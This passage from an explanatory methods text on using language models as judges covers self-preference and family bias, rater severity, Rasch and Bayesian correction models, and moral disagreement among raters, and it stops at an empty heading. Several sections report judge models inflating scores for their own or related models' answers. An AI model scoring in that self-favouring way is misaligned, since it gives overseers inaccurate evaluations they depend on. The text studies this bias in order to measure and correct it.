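The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, "family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it, and each is 0 otherwise. The constant a accounts for the judge's general strictness, and β measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. The bonus for the judge's own answers is γ, and the bonus for answers by other models in its family is λ. If a is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, a judge will give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer when people scored both at 0.5.

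Three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as judges. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B judged its own more harshly. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from related models. All these models are now old. The favouritism raised scores by only about 0.02, on a scale where most scores were between 0.9 and 1, but that is about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

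The regression needs accurate human scores. Suppose an unbiased judge tracks quality perfectly and writes answers that are 0.2 better than the others. If half the variance in the human scores within each group of answers is noise, the regression will estimate β as 0.5 instead of 1, explain only 0.1 of the 0.2 gap, and attribute the other 0.1 to self-preference. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time because most scores were high, but their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averaging the three scores reduces the noise, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models.

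A judge may also differ from people in other preferences. If it favours longer answers more than people do, this can look like self-preference in the regression, or hide real self-preference when the judge's own answers are short. In this dataset, controlling for length hardly changed the estimates.

### A fully crossed panel

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference with pairwise comparisons rather than a score for each answer. Judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge evaluated its own answers.

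A simple measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. This confuses preference with quality, because the judge from the strongest family will rightly support its own family more. In the study, the simple measure correlated with the families' strength at 0.95. Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge:

family preference = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other families' judges

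| Family of the answers | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Corrected measure | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Qwen's judge looks heavily biased and Yi's looks neutral by the simple measure, but both favour their own families equally by the corrected one. Yi's judge looks neutral because it supported Yi's answers about half the time. Those answers were the weakest in the panel, however, and the other judges supported them only 42% of the time. Across families, judges favoured their own by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

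Crossing the judges with the families can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. If all four favoured Qwen's formatting, Qwen would simply look stronger. Human verdicts provide a partial check. On comparisons where two people had agreed, adding their verdict to the analysis left the same-family effect almost unchanged. But the two people agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, so their verdicts are a rough guide to quality.

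Part of the effect may come from familiarity. Text from the judges' own families was about twice as predictable to them, token for token, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity caused the preference, since something else could make the text both more predictable and more likely to be favoured by the judge.

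The 6.7-point bonus may also understate the preference. In 55.4% of cases, a judge changed its choice when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted these cases as ties. The bonus was 21.1 points among the consistent choices, but those came disproportionately from the more consistent judges, so they aren't representative of the rest.

### Self-preference under rubrics

The narrow questions in a rubric might leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with 12 judges. They counted how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

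On instruction-following tasks, rubrics produced much less self-preference than choosing between two answers, but about as much as giving a single overall score. Objective criteria did not prevent self-preference. On coding tasks, where a program can check each criterion, GPT-5's ratio was 20. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because error rates cannot exceed 100%, so GPT-5 wrongly passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failures. Strong models also make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch, but when Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. It was zero in the easiest group.

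Self-recognition seems to matter, as Panickssery and colleagues had suggested. Judges from openly available models had a ratio of 1.88 when they correctly identified code as their own and 0.72 when they failed to recognize it.

HealthBench, a test of medical advice, has subjective criteria more like those in a moral rubric. Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different families as the reference. They measured each judge's deviation from that reference, then subtracted the judge's average deviation across all 12 models to correct for its general strictness. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points and GPT-5 by 4.6.

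As in the crossed panel, a model's ratings of its own answers can be compared with other judges' ratings of the same answers. Two Llama judges and two Qwen judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3.2 to 4.9 points, so only about 7 of the 10.9 points are specific to Gemma judging itself. The two Claude judges overrated GPT-5 by 1.0 and 1.9 points, which leaves a bonus of about 3 points when GPT-5 judges itself. Most of the less accurate judges underrated GPT-5, so comparing it with them would make the bonus larger.

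The bias was also stronger on negative criteria, which penalize an answer for doing something wrong, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals. It was comparatively weak on criteria about following instructions. A moral rubric with many criteria about tone or harmful advice may therefore be more vulnerable to this bias than one that mostly covers whether an answer mentions particular facts.

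### Authorship labels

Judges can also favour an answer because it is labelled as their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a pool of 200 sentences, then scored one another's sets on a 7-point scale. The models wrote no text, so a judge could not recognize its own prose.

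When the sets were unlabelled, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly. After Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. This fell to almost zero when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

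However, an average self-preference of zero doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased. When the researchers allowed self-preference to differ between judges, it typically varied by 0.4 to 0.6 points around the average. Some judges may have favoured their own sets while others marked theirs down.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each set as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.92 or 4.91, depending on who had made them, and sets labelled as another model's averaged 4.50 or 4.48. The label therefore changed the average score by about 0.4 points, and all ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own. The true author made almost no difference, but the researchers had chosen sets that the judge had scored alike without labels.

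Naming the model that wrote an answer can bias a judge's score through that model's reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which three commercial models judged blog posts under true and false names. The name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them with all three judges, which made Claude appear to favour itself and Gemini appear to mark itself down. In a moral evaluation, a target model may reveal its name in its answer, so the evaluator should remove such mentions before the judge sees the answer.

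### From other tasks to moral answers

None of these studies measured self-preference or family preference on a moral test. The findings on maths, code and exam questions depend on answers that are objectively wrong. HealthBench and the story-ingredient task are closer to moral tests because their criteria call for judgement.

The HealthBench results are mildly reassuring about MoReBench's judge, GPT-oss-120b. Its ratio was 1.00 for its own answers and only 1.10 for GPT-5's. But its ratio for its own code was 5.97, so a judge that is fair on one task may not be fair on another.

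The Claude and GPT judges in Huang's study of moral dilemmas never recorded opposite decisions, so a preference for models from the same family probably has little effect when a judge only classifies a stance. But when a judge grades the quality of a moral argument, it may prefer its own argument because it agrees with the conclusion, not because it wrote the argument.

### How well the remedies work

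| Remedy | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude self-judging | Removes self-preference, but a family bonus of 6.7 points remained | Awuni and colleagues |
| Use a majority vote of five families | GPT-5's ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 on code, with no clear reductions on instruction-following | Pombal and colleagues |
| Hide authorship | Avoids a label effect of about 0.4 on a 7-point scale | Chae and colleagues |
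| Rewrite all answers in one style | Excess over the reference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B model | Chen and colleagues |
| Compare answers on one quality at a time | Average reduction of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges | Yang and colleagues |
| Let the judge reason for longer | No consistent reduction, and sometimes an increase | Roytburg and colleagues, Pombal and colleagues, Yang and colleagues |

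The effects are on different scales, so their sizes can't be ranked directly. Excluding self-judging is the only remedy that removes self-preference completely. *EvalMORAAL* does this in its evaluation of moral judgement, in which models review one another's answers. But exclusion gives each model a different panel of judges. If models A, B and C judge one another and A is 6 points stricter than the other two, A's strictness lowers B's and C's average scores by 3 points each but doesn't affect A's own. The evaluator has to correct for this, or use only judges that are not being evaluated.

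Exclusion also requires the evaluator to know which models are related, and developer names don't reveal every relationship. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on data the judges generated. Chen and colleagues' reference panel may have had a similar problem. It included DeepSeek-V3, and DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which comes from the same developer as DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek-V3 favoured the distilled model's answers, the panel rated them too highly and the distilled model's real self-preference was larger than 4.8 points.

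Chen and colleagues also found that training two different models on the same data reduced the self-preference of both. This may not make either a fairer judge of other models, because the test compared only these two. If the shared training had led each to favour both of them over other models, the test would not have detected it.

Using a panel of judges from different model families dilutes the bias of any one judge. If one of five judges scores its own answers 4.6 points too high and the others are neutral, the panel's average for those answers rises by 0.9 points. The panel's composition still matters. In Awuni and colleagues' study, a panel with one judge related to a candidate produced a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Judges from different families also make some of the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't correct.

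Pombal and colleagues attribute the success of panels mainly to including accurate judges. Their regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average self-preference of a panel's members, not of its majority vote. The members' self-preference was higher in the more accurate panels. Accuracy is a good reason to choose a judge, but evaluators should measure the judge's self-preference separately.

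Hiding authorship is easy, but it only prevents the bias that a label would add. Rewriting the answers can disguise the style by which a judge recognizes its own work, and it cut the excess by about 60% for both Llama models in the table. In those tests, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote answers to general requests in an "attractive" style. Rewriting a moral answer this way could delete a reservation or make a tentative recommendation firm. A person should therefore compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals to check that the verdict, reasons and degree of confidence are unchanged.

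Comparing answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or logic, makes a judge model less likely to base every judgement on its general impression. But much of the average improvement came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%.

Longer reasoning can make a judge more accurate without making it fairer. On instruction-following tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of criteria correctly at its default setting and 92% at high effort, but its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. The ratio can rise even if the judge makes fewer mistakes about its own answers, as long as its mistakes about other models' answers fall faster. This is still a problem for comparing models, because the remaining mistakes favour the judge's own answers more than before.

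## Correcting for strict and lenient raters

If judge models are not allowed to score their own answers, each target model gets a different set of raters, and some raters are stricter than others. The same problem arises when human raters divide the answers among themselves.

Suppose one rater gives model A an average of 3.8 out of 5 and another gives model B an average of 3.4, so A appears to lead by 0.4. Both raters also scored a shared set of answers, on which the first rater's scores averaged 1.0 higher. The second rater would therefore have given A about 2.8. The adjusted difference is 2.8 − 3.4 = −0.6, so B leads.

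This correction assumes that the first rater is equally lenient towards all answers. It also adds uncertainty. If the gap between the raters varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1.0, ten shared answers give a 95% interval of about ±0.7 points, so B's lead could be an error in the correction. With 100 shared answers, the interval shrinks to ±0.2 points.

### Severity, halo, central tendency and drift

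Strictness, or severity, is one of four common rater effects. A severe rater gives lower scores than other raters to answers of the same quality.

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression affects the scores for separate qualities. A rater who likes an answer's recommendation may also give it high marks for logic and clarity. If that answer then beats another on five criteria, all five results may reflect the same impression.

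A rater with central tendency avoids the ends of the scale, which makes good and bad answers look more alike. If another rater gives answer A a 6 and answer B a 2, this rater might give them a 5 and a 3. Shifting all of this rater's scores by a constant can't restore the four-point gap. Judge models have similar biases, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that each judge it tested tended toward certain scores.

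Drift is a change in a rater's standards over time. A person may become more lenient after reading 200 answers, and an update can change a judge model. Drift distorts comparisons between target models if the rater scores them at different times.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates severity and answer quality together. It extends the Rasch model for rubric criteria to graded scores and adds a term for the rater:

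log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives an answer the score k on some criterion, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. The four terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the answer
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if good scores are harder to get on it
- ρ, the severity of the rater
- τₖ, the category threshold, or how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k

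Suppose an answer has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between scores 3 and 4 is 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.3. If that rater gives either a 3 or a 4, the probability of a 4 is 79%. For a strict rater with a severity of 0.5, that probability is 57%.

Statistical software finds the values that best fit all the ratings together. The evaluator then averages θ over each target model's answers and compares the averages, which no longer depend on which raters were strict.

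The thresholds can also reveal central tendency if each rater has a separate set. When a rater's thresholds are far apart, an answer has to be very good or very bad to get a score outside the middle of the scale.

### Correcting human scores

Researchers often check a judge model against human scores, so errors in those scores affect the check. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that large testing organizations train experienced raters, while AI projects often hire small groups of temporary raters, in which a few unusual raters can have a large influence.

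They reanalysed ratings that OpenAI had collected for a task outside moral evaluation. Fifteen people had scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four 7-point scales. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale for many sources.

In the raw averages, a model trained on human-written summaries ranked second among the language models, and one trained with human feedback ranked third. These two swapped places under a related statistical model without rater terms, and the ranking changed further when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish added those terms.

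Severity probably did not cause these shifts. The first swap happened before the analysis included raters. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered every source's scores alike. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source because the data could not support a single model with source as a factor. Comparisons between separate fits depend on what each fit treats as zero. In a moral evaluation, fitting one statistical model to the answers of all the target models would be safer.

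### Why raters must share answers

Suppose the first rater had scored only A's answers and the second only B's. A's lead of 0.4 could mean that the raters are equally strict and A is better by 0.4, or that the first rater is more lenient by 1.0 and A is worse by 0.6. Both explanations predict the same scores, so collecting more ratings in the same way can't show which is correct. Software may still print an estimate, but only by making an arbitrary assumption, such as that the raters are equally strict.

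Answers scored by more than one rater supply the missing information, but the raters don't all need to score the same ones. If raters 1 and 2 share some answers and raters 2 and 3 share others, the evaluator can compare raters 1 and 3 through rater 2, though the errors from both comparisons add up. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per answer, with overlap between the groups.

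The shared answers should come from every target model. If they all come from model A, the evaluator can't check whether the first rater is equally lenient towards model B.

### Misfit

After fitting the model, the evaluator can calculate each rating's residual, which is the actual score minus the score the model predicts. Misfit means that a rater's residuals are larger or smaller than the model predicts.

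A common fit statistic equals 1 when the residuals have the expected size. A value well above 1 indicates an erratic rater, such as a lenient one who sometimes gives excellent answers the lowest score. A value well below 1 means the scores are too predictable. Halo can cause this by making the scores for separate criteria rise and fall together.

In a moral evaluation, large residuals may come from a rater's carelessness or from a different moral view. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) explain in *Rating the Raters* that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the quality being measured, not as a reason to change the statistical model. An evaluator should therefore read the unusual ratings before removing any raters.

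Residuals can also show differences between people and judge models. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Rasch model to scores from eight human raters and another to scores from 17 small judge models, all for the same 1,600 news summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. The average sizes of their residuals for each summary and criterion correlated at only 0.15, so the cases where scores strayed furthest from the Rasch predictions mostly differed between the groups. With only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, the rank correlation was higher for quality, at 0.69, but was 0.09 for residuals.

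Noise in the residuals would lower their correlation even if both groups found the same cases hard, but it doesn't readily explain the differences between criteria. Cong and colleagues classed 75% of the factual consistency ratings as hard for the judges and 51% as hard for people. For coherence, they classed 35% as hard for the judges and 57% as hard for people.

### What agreement statistics leave out

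Evaluators usually check raters by measuring how well they agree, but no single statistic captures every kind of agreement. If one rater scores every answer exactly 1 point below another, their correlation is 1 and their rate of exact agreement is zero.

Exact agreement can also be high by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

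Suppose two raters each pass 90% of answers. If they decided at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is only 0.17. The summary ratings show a milder version of this problem. Pairs of raters gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily was 0.50, because most scores were near the top of the scale.

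None of these statistics identifies the cause of a disagreement. A low value could come from random error or from a difference in severity.

### The UK AI Security Institute's model

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a more flexible method from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It uses a Bayesian generalized linear model, which estimates the target models' performance and the raters' biases in one analysis. Several of their equations combine into this one:

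φ = β₀ + rater + target + (rater × target) + (length slope of the rater × length)

Here φ is a position on a continuous, unobserved scale, and β₀ is its average. Estimated cutpoints divide the scale into the scores that raters can give. As φ rises, higher scores become more likely. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so moving from 5 to 6 can require a larger improvement than moving from 9 to 10.

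The rater term represents each rater's severity. It can also account for the type of rater, by assuming that human raters' severities vary around one average and judge models' severities around another. The evaluator can then estimate how much stricter judge models are than human raters in general. This assumption also pulls the estimate for a rater with few ratings towards the average for that type, so three harsh scores don't make someone look extremely severe.

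The evaluator wants to know the target term, which raises or lowers a target model's scores from every rater. The rater-by-target interaction accounts for a rater treating one target model differently from the others. The table shows how this interaction differs from general severity.

| | Score for A | Score for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Rater 2, stricter with both | 5 | 4 | 1 |
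| Rater 3, stricter with A only | 5 | 6 | −1 |

Rater 2's severity doesn't change A's lead, but rater 3's interaction reverses it. The interaction is the difference between A's leads under two raters, which is 2 points for raters 1 and 3. The evaluator can't tell from these scores alone whether rater 3 is unfair to A or rater 1 favours it and, as with self-preference, needs a reference to decide.

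The individual interaction estimates are also hard to interpret. Dubois and colleagues give each combination of rater and target its own term, on top of the general rater and target terms. The data determine the differences between combinations, but how the model divides a high score between the target and the interaction depends partly on its starting assumptions. Evaluators should therefore report differences, such as the 2 points above, rather than single terms.

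A Bayesian analysis combines starting assumptions with the data to give a range of plausible values for each term and their probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends this approach because evaluations often have few or noisy ratings.

The fitted model can also help explain why raters disagree. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic for any number of raters, was below zero, which means agreement was worse than chance. Dubois and colleagues then removed each rater's estimated severity and simulated new scores. Alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in strictness. A later version of the work, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also covers correcting for the biases. All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real judges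 are.

### Adjusting for length and style

The last term in the equation gives each rater a length slope, the change in φ for each additional unit of length. Subtracting the effect of length is reasonable if a rater rewards words that add nothing. But a moral answer may be longer because it considers more people's interests, in which case the subtraction removes part of the reasoning the evaluator wants to measure.

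Suppose model A averages 4.2 with answers of 300 words and model B averages 3.5 with answers of 200 words. Among answers by the same model, the judge gives 0.5 points more for each extra 100 words. Adjusting fully for length would reduce A's lead from 0.7 to 0.2.

The evaluator can test how much of that 0.5 is bias by adding 100 words of repetition to a sample of answers. If the scores rise by 0.2, the judge is adding that much for length alone, and the other 0.3 probably reflects what the longer answers contain. A's adjusted lead is then 0.5. The test may underestimate the bias, because a judge may mark down obvious repetition but reward subtler padding.

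An evaluator can also compare the judge's scores with those of careful human raters. If the human scores rise by 0.3 per 100 words and the judge's rise by 0.5, the evaluator can subtract only the extra 0.2 per 100 words from the judge's scores. This assumes that the human raters don't reward padding.

Adjusting for style raises the same problem. It is fairly safe to adjust for headings and bullet points, which rarely affect the quality of moral advice. But a phrase such as "I'm not certain, because we don't know what she agreed to" may look like a cautious style, even though it identifies a missing fact that could change the verdict. A gentle tone could also be part of good advice to someone in distress, though it has little to do with whether an argument is valid.

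Evaluators should decide which features are irrelevant before they see how an adjustment affects the ranking. If the adjustment changes the ranking, they should report both the original and adjusted rankings.

### Judge models as raters of hate speech

Of the 2026 audits, Sachdeva and Boudol's study is the closest to moral evaluation, because deciding whether a comment dehumanizes someone requires a moral judgement. However, the judges rated social media comments written by people, not answers written by language models.

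The researchers used 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They placed nine judge models on the scale calibrated with these human ratings. A higher score means a more hateful comment, so a rater with high severity in the Rasch sense is slower to call a comment hateful. All nine judges had lower severity than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily.

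A single severity value did not fully describe how strict each judge was. All nine were especially likely to apply the general label "hate speech", but they were mostly less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Subtracting one number from all of a judge's scores would therefore correct the scores on some questions too much and on others too little.

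Sachdeva and Boudol also found that reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine judges significantly less likely to flag hate. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge in MoReBench, whose odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings fell by 46%. MoReBench uses different questions, so this figure doesn't apply there, but an evaluator could reverse the order of its criteria to test for a similar effect.

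Sachdeva and Boudol then tested for an interaction between the judge and the group that a comment attacked. It has the same form as an interaction between a rater and a target model. Of 126 combinations of judge and group, 82 differed significantly from what the judge's general severity predicted. All nine judges flagged comments about Muslims more readily, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The study used human ratings as the standard, so a bias among the human raters could produce the same pattern.

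High agreement did not guarantee that the judges used the scale properly. On the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, but the category thresholds were out of order. "Strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree". An evaluator can respond to this problem by merging neighbouring answers or rewriting the scale.

### Judge models as essay markers

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a larger audit, but of essay marking, which is further from moral evaluation. Twelve judge models scored 977 Portuguese essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and 11 of the models also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

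The judges' average scores for the Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points. Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. But every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so an evaluator who looked only at correlations would miss the difference in severity. On the English essays, the spread between judges was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

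Raters do not always differ greatly in severity. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of school writing scores, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity.

Severity also changed between versions of the same judge.

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
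| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If Sonnet 4.5 scored one target model and Sonnet 4.6 scored another, the second target would be at a 133-point disadvantage. Sunkavalli also lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so an evaluator may not be able to return to an earlier judge. All the judges ran on one company's platform, and changes to its software may have contributed to the shifts.

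An evaluator can detect such changes by having both versions score the same set of answers. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point shift, required about 100 essays.

Human-scored essays can be used to correct a judge's severity, but other errors remain. With 100 of these essays, subtracting each judge's average deviation reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points, and removing all 189 points of severity would still leave about 153. Part of the remaining error comes from errors in the human scores, which were taken from practice-essay websites with little information about the markers.

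Scoring an essay repeatedly helps even less, because averaging the scores reduces only the variance between repeats, which made up 7.8% of the total. The judges' severity accounted for 16.7%, and particular judges' reactions to particular essays accounted for 14.3%.

The evidence on central tendency was mixed. On the Portuguese essays, the judges seemed too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones. Errors in the human scores can create this pattern, because essays with very low scores include some that people underrated. To check the English essays, Sunkavalli sorted them by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with another person's. The judges compressed the scale on two of the four sets, did not compress it on the third, and exaggerated differences on the fourth.

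At first, the judges appeared to show about as much halo as the most affected human raters, or more. But when Sunkavalli had judges and two people score the same essays on the same qualities, no judge showed more halo than the more affected person. Scoring each quality in a separate request roughly halved the halo in a group of cheaper judges, from a median residual correlation of 0.31 to 0.16. An evaluator with a moral rubric could also try scoring each quality separately.

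### A bias that every rater shares

Rater corrections can't reveal a bias that all the judges share, and neither can Awuni and colleagues' crossed panel. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, but five judges all add 0.5 points to A's because they like its confident style. The judges may differ in severity, but each puts A ahead by 0.5, so the residuals are small, agreement is high, and the estimated rater-by-target interaction is zero.

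Unbiased judges would give these same scores if A were really 0.5 points better, so no model fitted to the scores alone can distinguish the two situations.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from shared preferences by adding assumptions. The method looks for patterns in how the judges' scores vary together across many answers, then treats one pattern as quality and the others as biases. On six rating tasks outside moral evaluation, its error was on average 17% lower than that of simple averaging.

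The method still has to decide which shared pattern represents quality. One version chooses the strongest by default. If the answers differ more in confidence than in moral quality, this version could treat confidence as quality and make the bias worse. On one preference task, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for simple averaging and 70% for another version. An evaluator would need some trusted scores to know which version to use.

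Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the default assumption may fail. In the example, people might score samples from A and B equally, which would reveal the judges' 0.5-point bias. If people also prefer confident prose, their scores will contain the same error. The evaluator could then rewrite A's answers in a less confident style, without changing their moral content, and check whether the scores fall.

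## Raters whose moral views differ

Corrections for rater severity assume that all raters are estimating the same quality, but in ethics, two careful raters can disagree about what makes an answer good.

Suppose a terminally ill patient asks her doctor to help her die, in a country where this is legal. Model A recommends helping her, because she is competent and has asked repeatedly. Model B recommends refusing and offering better palliative care. Rater 1 believes that a competent adult's choice about her own death is decisive, and rater 2 believes that a doctor must never intentionally end a life. They score both answers on a 7-point scale.

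| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (help her) | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Model B (refuse) | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

Both raters are equally strict on average, so correcting for severity does not change their scores. The averages make both answers look mediocre, although neither rater thinks either one is. If a panel had seven raters like rater 1 and two like rater 2, A would lead by 5.3 to 3.7. If it had two like rater 1 and seven like rater 2, B would lead by the same margin, so the ranking would depend on which raters the evaluator recruited. Removing the two raters like rater 2 from the first panel as "outliers" would increase A's lead from 1.7 points to 3.

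An evaluator can check whether a rater's departures from the majority reflect a moral disagreement or carelessness by looking for a pattern. If Rater 2's disagreement is moral, Rater 2 should score the same answer similarly when it comes up again, and should mark down other answers that recommend intentionally ending a life. The two raters should mostly agree on questions that don't involve the principle, such as whether an answer describes the law correctly. A careless rater's departures would not follow this pattern.

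### The same verdict for different reasons

Raters can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral cases. For some types of case, both groups also chose the reasons for their verdicts from a list that included harm, promise-keeping and respect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority's verdict in 88–89% of cases.

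The grounds matched much less often. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both raters chose by the number at least one of them chose. In cases about everyday right and wrong, this overlap averaged 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people, so most of the mismatch would remain if another person replaced the model.

The three leading models' stated moral grounds overlapped with one another at 0.69. A panel of judge models could therefore look much more united about moral grounds than a panel of people, and an evaluator who relied on it might not notice that the grounds were in dispute. The stated grounds may also not be what produced the models' verdicts.

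### Orientation and calibration

Raters can differ over which considerations count or over how strongly they count. Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, calls the first difference moral orientation and the second calibration, and measures them separately. The data are 3,032 English social media comments from a hate-speech collection, so the results may not apply to judgements of moral advice.

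Forty judge models scored how harmful or supportive each comment was towards a group, from −5 to +5. Chun placed the comments on six axes taken from moral foundations theory, the theory behind the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. For each of 50 categories of target, Chun then estimated two vectors, which here are lists of six numbers. The human vector, R, gives the weight of each axis in predicting people's scores, and the judge's vector, C, does the same for the judge. Two measures compare them:

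orientation fit = ½ × (1 + R·C / (‖R‖ ‖C‖))

calibration error = √(Σ(Cₖ − Rₖ)² / 6)

The fraction in the first formula is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Orientation fit is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Calibration error is the typical difference between the judge's weight and the human weight on an axis.

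Suppose people respond only to harm, with a weight of 0.2, and all weights not shown are zero.

| Judge | Weight on harm | Weight on purity | Orientation fit | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreacts to harm | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| Responds to purity instead | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Rescaling can correct the first judge's scores but not the second's, because the second judge, despite its smaller calibration error, responds to the wrong consideration. Chun calls the second pattern an orientation gap and considers it the hardest failure for an audit to detect.

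Of the 13 judges that looked well aligned in their median category, 12 had an orientation gap in at least one category. This could happen even if gaps were rare, because each judge was tested in about 50 categories. If each category carried an independent 5% risk of a gap, 92% of judges would have at least one.

Chun's main finding is that orientation and calibration are more closely linked in people than in judge models. As orientation fit rose, calibration error fell more steeply among people (a slope of −1.32) than among judge models (−0.27). Chun suggests that people learn what matters and how strongly to react at the same time, while models learn moral concepts in pre-training and how strongly to respond in later training. Chun did not test this explanation.

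The difference in slopes is weak evidence of separability. Orientation fit explained 76% of the variation in calibration error among judges and only 56% among people, so it predicted the judges' errors better. The two measures also overlap mathematically. In the example, the judge that responds to purity reacts exactly as strongly as people do, yet it has a calibration error because its vector points in a different direction. If all the vectors have length L, then

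calibration error = L × √(2(1 − orientation fit) / 3)

Doubling L doubles the slope, so people's slope could be steeper just because their vectors were longer, which could happen if individual raters' weights were noisier. Comparing the lengths of R and C directly would better test whether a judge reacts too strongly.

The distinction between orientation and calibration is still useful for moral ratings. Raters 1 and 2 differ in orientation. A third rater who shared rater 1's principle but scored the answers 7 and 2 would differ from rater 1 mainly in calibration, so it would be reasonable to rescale the third rater's scores.

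### Correlation and agreement with people

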